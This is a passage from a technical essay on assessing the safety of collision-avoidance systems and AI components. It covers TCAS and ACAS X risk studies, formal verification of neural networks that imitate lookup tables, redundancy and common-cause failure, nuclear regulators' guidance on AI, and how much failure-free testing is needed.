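Realistic pilots induce fewer collisions than ideal ones with a single equipped aircraft (0.045 against 0.137), because an aircraft without TCAS can't receive a harmful advisory and a pilot who ignores advisories ignores the harmful ones too. But missing equipment and ignored advisories also leave many more collisions unresolved, so the total is higher.

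Much of the benefit comes from the warning of nearby traffic that TCAS gives the pilot before it issues an advisory. This warning may prompt the pilot to look out of the window or call the controller. When Arino and colleagues removed the effect of such prompts from the calculation, the ratio for the whole airspace rose from 0.299 to 0.569.

### Pilots and the other aircraft

Arino and colleagues obtained flight recordings of 56 advisories that required a manoeuvre. The pilots reacted to only 31 of them, and none of their reactions came close to the standard one. Some pilots climbed or descended faster than TCAS had asked, while others started late and moved too gently. The team then simulated airspaces in which every pilot behaved in one of these ways:

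| Response of all pilots | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.037 | 0.090 |
| Aggressive | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Slow | 0.337 | 0.633 |

Slow pilots raise the risk ratio sevenfold and the induced part ninefold. An advisory is a prediction that a certain manoeuvre, begun at a certain time, will open a gap. A pilot who has to pass below another aircraft and starts late may be level with it at the worst moment. (The aggressive response looks best here, but it carries aircraft further from their assigned altitudes, which disrupts air traffic control and can bring them nearer to others.)

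Despite better training, pilots still often failed to follow TCAS advisories correctly in 2009. *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010), a study of British and French radar data by the European air navigation agency EUROCONTROL and its contractors, found that pilots correctly followed 55% of climb and descend advisories at altitudes below 13,500 feet and 65% of those above.

A pilot who ignores an advisory also endangers the other aircraft. ICAO's 1997 performance standard limits the risk ratio that the rules may produce when an aircraft's own pilot responds ideally. The limit is 0.18 if the other aircraft has no TCAS, 0.04 if it has TCAS and its pilot obeys, and 0.32 if it has TCAS and its pilot does not obey. The last case is worse than meeting an aircraft with no TCAS because the two units have coordinated opposite manoeuvres and only one aircraft carries out its part.

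The risk ratio also depends on the kind of traffic. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, ran version 7.0 of the software on 500,000 encounters from a new American model. When one pilot ignored the advisory, the risk ratio was 0.099, whereas it had been 0.231 for the same software in the European model. Between 60% and 75% of the aircraft in the American encounters were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones, and the path of a climbing or descending aircraft is harder for TCAS to predict.

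### Why the induced ratio cannot be multiplied by a guess

The European result depended most on the assumed collision rate without TCAS, which Arino and colleagues set at 30 per billion flight hours. They chose this as the most realistic figure they could find, but added that they would not wish to defend it.

This is because induced collisions depend on how much traffic triggers advisories, and hardly at all on the baseline collision risk. The forklift function was harmful in a well-separated warehouse for the same reason.

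Carpenter explains why the 1993 induced ratio of 0.04 can't be multiplied by a guessed collision rate to find how many collisions TCAS causes. The models behind the ratio had their own collision rates built in, which nobody knew, and the induced ratio goes up when analysts lower the baseline rate in such a model. So if someone guesses that there is one collision per million flight hours without TCAS, they can't conclude that TCAS causes 4 per 100 million.

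The multiplication works for the 2002 study because the baseline is known. An induced ratio of 0.045 times 30 gives 1.35 induced collisions per billion flight hours. If the true baseline were 15, TCAS would still induce about 1.35, so the induced ratio would be 0.09. Multiplying the old ratio of 0.045 by 15 would give half the correct rate. If the unresolved share stayed at 0.254, the total ratio would rise from 0.299 to 0.344.

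On the same assumptions, TCAS would stop being worthwhile at a baseline of about 1.8 collisions per billion flight hours, roughly a seventeenth of the assumed figure. Carpenter accepted that a perfectly safe airspace might be better off without the system, but knew of no real airspace where experts expected it to do harm. The conclusion that TCAS lowers total risk therefore holds even if the baseline is off by a large amount, but the estimated size of the benefit would then be wrong.

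### The flaws in version 7.0

The European study used version 7.0 of the software, which lowered total risk in every scenario that Arino and colleagues reported. That version also had two flaws that caused or nearly caused deaths.

If a pilot does not follow an advisory, TCAS may need to reverse the other aircraft's advisory from descend to climb. Version 7.0 could make one such reversal, but not while the two aircraft were at the same altitude and moving up or down together. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Their TCAS then told them to climb, but they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS, which told them to descend. The aircraft stayed level with each other as they descended, and collided at 34,890 feet. Analysts had predicted the flaw from simulations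 in early 2000.

The other flaw was the wording of the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which version 7.0 used when a climbing or descending aircraft needed to slow its vertical movement. The announcement didn't specify the direction, and some cockpit displays were easy to misread. In 2003 an Airbus A320 over France was climbing at about 3,300 feet per minute when TCAS called for no more than 1,000. The crew increased the climb to over 6,000 feet per minute and passed another A320 with 300 feet of vertical separation. Several airlines found that crews did the opposite of what was intended in nearly 5% of these advisories. The phrase had replaced the previous version's "Reduce climb, reduce climb" because some pilots had heard "Climb".

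EUROCONTROL estimated the danger by multiplying how often each error occurred by the chance that it would end in a collision. Reversal failures occurred about 4.7 times per million flight hours, and roughly one in 210 would end in a collision, judging by how closely the aircraft had passed. Wrong-way responses occurred 3.8 times per million flight hours, and about one in 700 would end in a collision. Together these gave 2.7 collisions per 100 million flight hours, or one every three years in Europe. That is more than 25 times the tolerable rate for catastrophic events due to equipment, which is one per billion flight hours.

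This estimate is hard to reconcile with the European safety study. In the study's units, it is 27 collisions per billion flight hours. Arino and colleagues had assumed only 30 in an airspace with no TCAS, and their ratio of 0.299 leaves about 9 from all causes once TCAS is in use. The estimated frequency of reversal failures rested on only two events at one airline. In 2010, with more data, EUROCONTROL cut the total to 9.8 per billion, and noted that a method from Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives results a quarter as high. That would be about 2.5 per billion, which fits within the 9 but is still above the tolerable rate. Version 7.0 clearly lowers overall risk at these lower figures, though most of that reduction would have gone at the original 27.

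TCAS would have had trouble with the one-per-billion limit even without these flaws, since the 2002 study already implied 1.35 induced collisions per billion. Arino and colleagues observed that engineers would require any other system's rate of destroying aircraft to be acceptably low in itself. In 1989 ICAO's panel set upper limits on both unresolved and induced collisions. It set them aside four years later, reasoning that they constrained how controllers manage traffic rather than how engineers design TCAS. According to Carpenter, TCAS never met the limits.

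### What version 7.1 changed

Version 7.1 checks whether each aircraft is following its advisory, and can reverse the advisory sooner if one is not. It also replaces the ambiguous phrase with "Level off, level off". A 2011 European regulation made Version 7.1 mandatory.

In the American encounter model, the improvement looks tiny. Espindle and colleagues found that the ratio fell from 0.0161 to 0.0159 when both pilots obeyed, and from 0.0985 to 0.0961 when one did not. Nearly all of the second drop came from induced near-collisions, whose contribution fell from 0.0449 to 0.0427. A flaw that occurs a few times in a million flight hours has little effect on an average over all encounters, even if it kills everyone on board two aircraft each time.

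To examine such rare cases, engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generated 8.4 million deliberately difficult encounters, with manoeuvres timed to defeat TCAS. Chludzinski compared the two versions on these encounters. When one pilot ignored the advisory, version 7.1 avoided 648 near-collisions that occurred with version 7.0, but produced 40 new ones. When both pilots obeyed, it avoided none and produced 23 new ones, of which 21 were induced. Most of these involved an aircraft that was climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute when it received an advisory to change vertical direction. Because the aircraft took time to do so, the new logic wrongly classified it as disobeying and reversed the advisory unnecessarily.

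The stress test can't give a risk ratio, because its encounters weren't chosen to match real traffic. But it shows how a repair can induce new accidents, and which situations to examine before deciding whether those accidents matter. Chludzinski judged the 23 cases undesirable but no cause for alarm, because they combined extreme vertical speeds with an uncommon mix of equipment.

### ACAS X: logic from a cost function

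Every repair to TCAS meant changing hand-written rules whose interactions were hard to foresee. For the FAA's successor system, ACAS X, engineers write a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave over the next few seconds, rather than rules for when to climb. They also assign a penalty to each unwanted outcome. The penalty is large for a near-collision and small for an advisory, with a reversal penalized somewhat more than an advisory.

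A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For one second before that moment, it calculates which action has the lowest expected penalty for each possible combination of altitudes, vertical speeds and current advisory. It uses those results to find the best action two seconds before, then three, and so on, and stores the expected penalties in a large table. In flight, the system estimates the situation from its imperfect measurements, looks up the penalties and chooses the action with the lowest one.

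In an invented example, a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of 10. The system should then issue an advisory whenever it cuts the chance of a near-collision by more than one in 1,000. If the engineers raise the penalty for an advisory to 50, the threshold becomes five in 1,000. Pilots get fewer false activations, but more near-collisions go unresolved. The penalty for a near-collision is the same whether the system caused it or failed to prevent it, so the optimisation reduces the sum of unresolved and induced risk, regardless of the split between them.

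This is optimisation rather than machine learning, since the table does not come from training examples. But no person wrote the resulting logic, so testing it in simulation matters even more than it did for TCAS. Researchers have also compressed such tables into neural networks, which the next section covers.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares the airliner version, ACAS Xa, with TCAS 7.1. The encounter model drew on 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries, and the simulated encounters were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. When pilots followed the advisories, ACAS Xa had a risk ratio between 0.037 and 0.042, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its satellite position, compared with about 0.049 for TCAS 7.1 on the same encounters. When one of two pilots ignored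 the advisory, the risk was about 47% lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories. Pilots who get fewer needless advisories may be readier to follow the important ones, and the risk ratio does not include this possible benefit.

EUROCONTROL's team looked mainly for measures on which the new system, ACAS Xa, did worse than TCAS 7.1, and found several. This approach helps guard against collecting only favourable evidence. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS 7.1 was slightly more effective when both aircraft had collision avoidance. In the same band, with the largest measurement errors that the standard allows and other aircraft that did not broadcast their position, ACAS Xa left 39% more risk than TCAS, at 94% confidence. The team traced this to induced near-collisions in which one aircraft was chasing another up or down. ACAS Xa sometimes issued a level-off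 instruction that took the aircraft through the other's altitude.

ACAS Xa also missed one of the guideline thresholds. At least 95% of very close encounters were supposed to trigger an advisory, but only 85% did, compared with 97% for TCAS. In all the encounters without an advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from the missing advisories. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting the system for use in Europe and monitoring it in service.

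### When the encounter model is wrong

The safety version of the encounter model is based on 22,876 recorded encounters, so the 30 billion simulated flight hours can make the evidence seem more extensive than it is. Running more simulations reduces random error, but every run repeats any mistakes in the model.

In the earliest studies, published in 1983 and 1985, the American research organisation MITRE estimated that TCAS would cut the risk of collision to 0.053 of its level without TCAS if all aircraft reported their altitude, with only 0.018 induced by TCAS itself. MITRE assumed that an aircraft was no more likely to level off during a close encounter than at any other time. In controlled airspace, though, aircraft often come close because a controller has told one to level off a safe distance above or below the other. TCAS may detect the fast climb towards another aircraft and intervene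 when the situation is already under control. MITRE had looked for such problems in 641 hours of flight data and found none, but that is very little data for an event this rare. When British researchers ran the TCAS rules on real encounters from radar recordings between 1987 and 1989, the results were much worse. One way of counting gave a risk ratio of 4, although it included aircraft that missed each other by two nautical miles.

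Better data helps but does not remove the problem. Arino and colleagues pooled French and English encounters because neither country alone had enough, and acknowledged that the combined data describes neither country's airspace. Two teams then independently programmed the same European model and got risk ratios that differed by about 50%. Traffic also changes. Controllers told EUROCONTROL that aircraft now fly higher and at more varied speeds than when the previous European models were built, and the 2022 model reflects traffic from 2015 and 2016.

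Some situations are too rare to model, such as an advisory that sends an aircraft towards a third one. The induced risk then falls on people who were not in the original encounter. Arino and colleagues searched six months of English radar data for such cases, and their estimate of the danger depended on a single encounter. Twenty years later, EUROCONTROL still had too few recordings to build a European model of encounters between three or more aircraft.

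Running the same encounters twice also leaves out human adaptation. If controllers let aircraft pass closer because they expect TCAS to catch any mistakes, the simulated ratio stays the same. To address this, ICAO's rules require controllers to treat aircraft with and without TCAS identically and to ignore TCAS when planning their services. The simulations rely on controllers following these rules but can't show whether they do.

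Analysts found the reversal problem in version 7.0 through simulation, because it was visible from the aircraft's paths alone. Flight recordings and reports from pilots and controllers revealed the misunderstood announcement. A standard simulation could not have exposed this second flaw, because the simulated pilot always moves in the intended direction.

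## Formal proof and design analysis of the AI component

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody has simulated, provided engineers can write down exactly what they want to prove. Collision avoidance suits this approach because the tables behind ACAS X give a correct answer for each situation they list. Since 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to imitate those tables and then tried to prove that the networks are safe.

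Engineers use neural networks to imitate the tables because aircraft computers have too little memory. The table for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the system, which advises turns, needs more than 2 gigabytes even after thinning, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A set of 45 small networks fits into less than 3 megabytes. The drawback is that a network calculates each answer afresh and may get some wrong, whereas engineers can look up any entry in a table.

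### What the early proofs covered

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made the first major attempt with *Reluplex*, a method they tested on prototype ACAS Xu networks. Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. If engineers knew which units were at zero, checking a rule would take only linear arithmetic, but each network has 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex leaves the units undecided at first and searches for an input that would break a stated rule. It sets a unit to one of its two cases only when the search gets stuck. If the search ends without finding such an input, the rule holds for every input in the range being checked.

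Katz and colleagues checked ten rules. For example, they proved on 42 networks that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Other rules gave more trouble:

- A rule about distant, slower aircraft held for 41 networks, but the search ran out of time on the other four.
- A second rule about such aircraft failed on 35 networks. The team judged this acceptable, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory.
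- The search also ran out of time on the rule that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.
- Another rule for large vertical separation failed at an input where the network disagreed with the table. The team planned to retrain that network.

All four concern aircraft that pose little threat, so the likely error is a needless turn. The proofs therefore covered failures to act more completely than false activations. The software also rounded its numbers, and Katz and colleagues could not rule out false proofs caused by rounding.

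A bigger limitation is that each rule covers only one decision. A network could satisfy all ten rules and still bring two aircraft too close together through a series of advisories that each look reasonable.

### Proving that a near-collision cannot happen

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) added aircraft movement to the analysis to cover whole encounters in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They built two simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, one for climbs and descents and one for turns.

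Their method divides all possible situations into small cells. Verification software finds every advisory the network might give in each cell. The method then works out which cells the aircraft could occupy one second later, and repeats this second by second. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and never includes a near-collision, none can happen under the assumptions. The method overestimates where the aircraft could go, so a failed proof does not mean the system is unsafe.

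The proof succeeded for the vertical system with the other aircraft in level flight. The aircraft would be at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation, well above the 100-foot threshold for a near-collision. The networks disagreed with their table about 5% of the time, so a network can be provably safe without matching its table exactly.

This result is stronger than a low risk ratio because, within the assumptions, it rules out both unresolved and induced near-collisions. But the assumptions are demanding. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the pilot a delay of up to three seconds, near-collisions became reachable. The network kept reversing its advice because the pilot was still following an earlier instruction. Adding a simple rule that blocked a second reversal restored the proof. Even then, the proof allows less delay than the five seconds assumed for the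 standard pilot in the TCAS simulations.

The turning system was more fragile. The first proof held only if the other aircraft flew perfectly straight and the pilot turned at exactly the expected rate. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for issuing an advisory and retrained the networks. The new proof tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but the retrained system gave more advisories. Needless advisories don't affect whether the proof succeeds, and a near-collision with a chance of one in a billion counts as much as a likely one. A developer who retrains until the proof succeeds could therefore increase induced risk that the proof does not cover, such as the risk of turning an aircraft towards a third one.

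The proof for the turning system failed under two further changes. One allowed an error of up to 5% in the measured position. The other gave both aircraft the same speed, which could in principle let one keep up with the other and chase it into a near-collision.

### Safety Nets: a network with a list of its mistakes

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center find and correct every network output that differs from the table, instead of proving that the network is safe. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on tables from the same two open-source systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

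The tables cover a grid of situations. In the vertical table, for example, the altitude difference between the aircraft goes up in steps of 25 feet when they are close and 1,000 feet when they are far apart. Christensen and colleagues train networks on every grid point and then run them on the same points. Wherever a network's advisory differs from the table's, they store the point and the table's advisory in a list. In flight, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point. It uses the stored advisory if that point is on the list and the network's advisory otherwise.

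| | Turning system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections in the list (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of networks and list together | 4.8 MB | 223 MB |

Training and testing on the same data is normally a serious mistake, because a network can do well on the examples it was trained on and badly on new ones. Here the rounding keeps every input on the grid, so the check covers every input the network can receive. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several objectives in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's draft guidance, including the one on performance with new inputs. A poor network would also pass, since it would only need a longer list.

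The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 gigabytes that a table for the real ACAS X would need, but their own tables are much smaller. The Safety Nets also keep only the best advisory for each point, so a plain table with one byte per grid point would hold the same information in about 2 megabytes for the turning system and 35 for the vertical one. Both tables would be smaller than the Safety Nets and would not need a neural network. Tighter packing could shrink the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 megabytes, only a modest gain over the plain table.

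A network may be easier to justify at full scale, where each part of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points instead of 54,000. Christensen and colleagues expect a full-scale Safety Net to be considerably larger than theirs, and they present their work as a demonstration of the method.

### What agreement with the table leaves open

A network that perfectly copies a table has the same effect on risk as the table. If developers measure a risk ratio of 0.04 for the table in simulations, they can claim the same ratio for the network. If the table gives bad advice in some situation, the network gives the same advice and still scores 100% on the check. The check therefore supports only the step in a safety case from the table to the network, and developers need separate evidence that the table lowers risk.

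That evidence is thin for these tables. EUROCONTROL's favourable results were for the real ACAS Xa, not for research versions inspired by early prototypes. The turning table also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 120 knots, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. Julian and Kochenderfer could not complete their proof for the case of equal speeds.

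The guarantee also applies only at the grid points, and aircraft are nearly always between them. The original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points, whereas a Safety Net uses the nearest one. In the turning table, the direction to the other aircraft is divided into steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can shift it by up to 4.5 degrees. At 21,000 feet, that places the other aircraft about 1,650 feet to one side of its true position, more than three times the horizontal limit for a near-collision. The advisory may still be right, because aircraft that far apart have time to correct their course, but the check cannot establish that it is.

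An earlier, 2021 version of the method did cover the space between grid points. It used verification software to compare the network with the table over whole boxes of inputs, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. A more practical test would be to run the original table and the Safety Net through the same simulated encounters and compare the near-collisions.

### Three ways to contain a failure

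Most AI safety functions have no table of correct responses to copy. Nobody can list every possible camera image of a warehouse with the right response to each, so developers can't check a person detector against such a table. They can instead design the rest of the system so that the detector's failures do less harm.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommend relying on design in this way. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), they wrote that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail within a system. They concluded that confidence may have to come from how the AI and the other components fit together. The next section looks at how far statistical testing can help quantify the likelihood of failure.

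A conventional back-up, such as a fixed temperature limit, acts when the AI does not. Engineers can assess it with existing standards, but it must be able to detect the same danger. A person is a weaker back-up than they may seem because, as CNSC, ONR and NRC warn, operators may come to assume the AI is always correct, stop checking it and so miss its failures.

**A supervisor** limits what the AI can do. Julian and Kochenderfer's rule against a second reversal is a simple example. If every action within the limits is safe, the AI's reasons for choosing one matter much less. But such a supervisor can't trigger an action when the AI outputs none, and its limits may block an action that is needed. If a supervisor on a forklift lets the AI slow the truck but prevents hard braking, fewer loads will fall off, but the truck may not stop in time to avoid hitting a person.

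**Redundant models with voting** can reduce both missed demands and reactions to harmless situations. Suppose three detectors each miss 1 demand in 10 and each react to 1 harmless situation in 100, and the machine acts when at least two react. If their errors are independent, the group misses about 1 demand in 36 and reacts to about 3 harmless situations in 10,000. If all three learned from the same pictures and make the same errors, the group still misses 1 demand in 10 and reacts to 1 harmless situation in 100.

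### When both channels fail together

The same problem affects an AI paired with a conventional device. Suppose a forklift has an AI camera that misses 1 demand in 10 and a laser scanner that misses 1 in 100, and either can stop the forklift. Out of 10,000 demands, the laser misses 100. If the camera's failures are independent of the laser's, the camera misses 10 of those 100, so the pair misses 1 demand in 1,000. But if the camera misses all 100, the pair is no better than the laser alone.

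Developers therefore need to know how often the camera misses demands that the laser has already missed, because the camera's overall miss rate does not measure how much it adds to the laser. A test with 10,000 demands includes only about 100 that the laser misses.

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause, such as the loss of a shared power supply, disables several channels at once. Channels that share no parts can also fail together because the same conditions are hard for both. Suppose a tenth of the demands occur in thick dust. The camera misses 55% of these and 5% of the rest, which averages 1 in 10. The laser misses 5.5% in dust and 0.5% otherwise, which averages 1 in 100. Even if their failures are independent within each condition, both miss about 1 in 300 demands, roughly three times the 1 in 1,000 obtained by multiplying the two averages.

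False activations add up if either channel can act alone. Suppose the camera causes 50 false stops per million operating hours and the laser causes 5:

| Arrangement | Missed, independent failures | Missed, failures coincide as far as possible | False stops per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Either can stop the truck | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | up to 55 |
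| Both must agree | about 1 in 9 | 1 in 10 | at most 5 |

Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false stops if they are independent, but the truck then misses at least as many demands as the camera does.

Adding the AI can easily increase injuries even when it improves detection. Suppose the trucks would injure 10 people per million hours with no protection, and 2% of false stops injure somebody. With the laser alone, missed demands cause 0.1 injuries per million hours and false stops cause another 0.1, for a total of 0.2. With the camera added, missed demands cause only 0.01 if failures are independent, but the pair's 55 false stops cause 1.1. The total is then 1.11, more than five times as high.

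The right baseline for the camera is the harm that remains with the laser in place. The camera can prevent at most 0.1 injuries per million hours, so it is worth adding only if it causes fewer than 4.5 false stops per million hours.

### Nuclear plants, where accident statistics cannot settle the matter

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to compare accident rates with and without an AI function, so regulators have to judge the design instead. The 2024 paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC sets out principles for doing this, though it is neither requirements nor formal guidance.

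The regulators start from an existing engineering rule that a system should use the simplest technology suited to the job, because people can analyse how simple devices fail. This can mean not using AI at all, or putting a simple device alongside the AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. The regulators consider it impossible to gain significant assurance about most AI systems from testing alone, and expect some consequences to be so severe that using AI is very hard to justify.

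The regulators also give an example in which the benefits of AI may outweigh its risks. Workers who handle radioactive material in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall, receive some radiation. An AI-controlled machine could do the work instead. It might damage the cabinet and let material escape, but the regulators suggest that this risk may be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' dose. They also advise designers to plan how to recover if the AI fails.

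The benefit in this example is unusually easy to establish, because operators can measure the dose that workers receive now and no accident has to happen first. The induced risk is harder to estimate, given the regulators' own view that nobody can quantify how often the AI will fail. The argument is therefore strongest where something simple limits the damage, such as a mechanical stop that keeps the machine's arm away from the cabinet wall. ONR had already explored the idea in 2023, when an AI-controlled robotic glove box was one of two test applications in its *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*. (In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before anyone applies for approval.)

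The regulators' other main example shows how AI can add risk indirectly. An operator uses AI to analyse maintenance records for a plant's turbine and decide which jobs to skip. With less maintenance, the turbine shuts down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown can make the reactor shut down too, which puts extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. Someone who reviewed only the AI's direct effects could easily class it as harmless, although its effect on the demand rate would put it at Level C in TR 5469.

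### What nuclear regulators have said since

The NRC finished a review of its rules and more than 500 regulatory guides in October 2024 and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the guides on safety-related software were adequate for AI but might need additions. But in February 2025 an NRC official said the agency was still examining what applicants would have to show to prove an AI safe and secure enough, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

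An international project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency met the same difficulty, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. Participants saw value in using AI to monitor plants in real time, but found justifying its use technically an ongoing challenge. They also concluded that being able to explain an AI's output is not enough where failure would have serious consequences.

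Britain has examined specific cases in the most detail. In a seven-month project described in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), regulators and nuclear companies worked through two uses of image-recognition AI. One looks for defects in X-ray images of welds, and the other helps to sort nuclear waste by how radioactive it is. The participants drafted parts of a safety case for each, built on three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system initially meets them, and it will continue to meet them. The workshops also compared the AI with conventional solutions to judge whether risk would be as low as reasonably practicable, but this comparison was not part of the three claims.

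The weld example also shows why good safety records make AI harder to test. Nuclear manufacturers produce few defective welds, so developers have few pictures of defects for training. They may have to use artificial images or images from other industries, and would then need to show that these resemble real defects. However, a person can check the AI's finding against the X-ray before anyone acts on it.

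ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would conflict with British regulation, but its report is neither an approval nor a formal regulatory position. When announcing the report, ONR (2026) stressed that safety depends on how each application is designed and used. ONR also suggests that operators may need extra protective measures for a new AI system until they understand its risks better.

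Progress has been limited on AI whose failure would have significant consequences. Research commissioned by ONR and published in April 2026 found no suitable way yet to assure such systems, but concluded that many uses are workable if conventional technology operates alongside the AI. ONR now sees signs that a suitable overall design could make an adequate safety case possible in some applications. It knew of only limited examples worldwide of AI in nuclear operations, particularly in support of safety-related functions.

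Other uses are spreading faster. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) cites an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI for their operations that year and that most had accepted. Its example was a virtual assistant, which is very different from a reactor's protection system. But if staff use such an assistant to plan maintenance, the turbine example applies to them too. Operators could look for that effect without waiting for an accident by comparing the number of unplanned shutdowns before and after they introduce the assistant.

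## How much failure-free testing is needed

Nuclear regulators doubt that testing alone can give much assurance about an AI system. The amount of assurance it can give depends mainly on how rare failures have to be.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a safety function may miss at most 1 demand in 100. Testers put it through n demands, and it handles all of them correctly. If its true chance of missing a demand is p, and the demands are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want a function that misses its target to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

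(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. So:

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Permitted misses | Demands needed with no miss | Demands needed with one miss (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,000 |

If a test track can stage a demand every five minutes, the top row takes about 25 hours and the bottom row about 2,500.

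Engineers call this 95% confidence, but a function that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough. If a company submitted only bad functions, every one that passed would be bad. Good functions also often fail the test. One that misses only 1 demand in 1,000, ten times better than the target of 1 in 100, has about a one in four chance of missing at least one of the 299 demands. Testers can allow for one miss by running about 470 demands, but they have to decide this before they start. If they instead repeat the shorter test until they get a clean run, a bad function can have more than a 5% chance of passing.

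### Miles instead of demands

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, traffic on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. (Driverless fleets have by now covered distances of this order, and a later section looks at their crash records.)

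Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving, because two similar rates produce similar numbers of deaths. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the expected number of deaths over 275 million miles is 3.0 with human drivers and 2.4 with the cars, and these are too close to tell apart. Over 11 billion miles, the expected numbers are about 124 and 99. Chance makes these counts vary by roughly 10 in either direction, so a gap of 25 will usually be detectable. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 11 billion miles gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at 95% confidence. The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive that far. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

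These figures are best cases because the calculation treats the human death rate as exactly known, although it changes over time. The rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it was 1.12 in 2015 according to testimony published by RAND. That rise of almost 3% is more than half the 5% improvement that 215 billion miles would be enough to detect.

### Four assumptions that machine learning strains

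The formula assumes that the tests match real use, the demands are independent, the labels are correct, and the system stays the same.

The mix of inputs that a system meets in service is its operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe testing based on this profile as established practice for conventional software but still at an early stage for machine learning. Testing that ignores the profile can pass a system that fails too often. For example, a hypothetical person detector misses 1 demand in 1,000 in clear air and 1 in 5 in thick dust, and a tenth of all demands come in dust. Overall, it misses about 1 in 50. If testers try it only in clear air, it still has a 74% chance of passing the test for a miss rate of 1 in 100.

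One remedy is to estimate a separate failure probability for each kind of situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) proposes. A site manager could then weight the results by how dusty the site is. But each situation needs enough tests of its own, so ten situations with a limit of 1 in 100 each would take about 3,000 demands.

Independence fails when testers count the same event many times. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second will produce 300 pictures of one pedestrian in ten seconds, which is much closer to one demand than to 300. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how confident an assessor with some doubt about independence may be. In their example, clean results raise confidence at first but eventually lower it towards zero. A very long clean run can mean that the software is good or that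 conditions stayed easy, and their worst-case calculation gives more and more weight to easy conditions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a few failures can let confidence keep growing, presumably because they show that the tests can expose faults.

Wrong labels limit how low a failure rate a test can support. In the stop-sign example, one wrong label in 1,000 more than halved the permitted number of misses. If every wrong label may hide a miss, no number of tests can support a target of 1 in 10,000 at that error rate. Data from real driving is also hard to interpret, because when a car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and Salako and Muhammad note that the answer depends on the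 model used for the reconstruction.

The assumption that the system stays unchanged is usually the weakest. In a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Koopman points out that every software update may invalidate earlier experience, and that updates may come weekly. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would drive 420,000 miles in a week. If each update invalidated all earlier evidence, a week without a death would support an upper limit of only one death per 140,000 miles, about 650 times the human rate.

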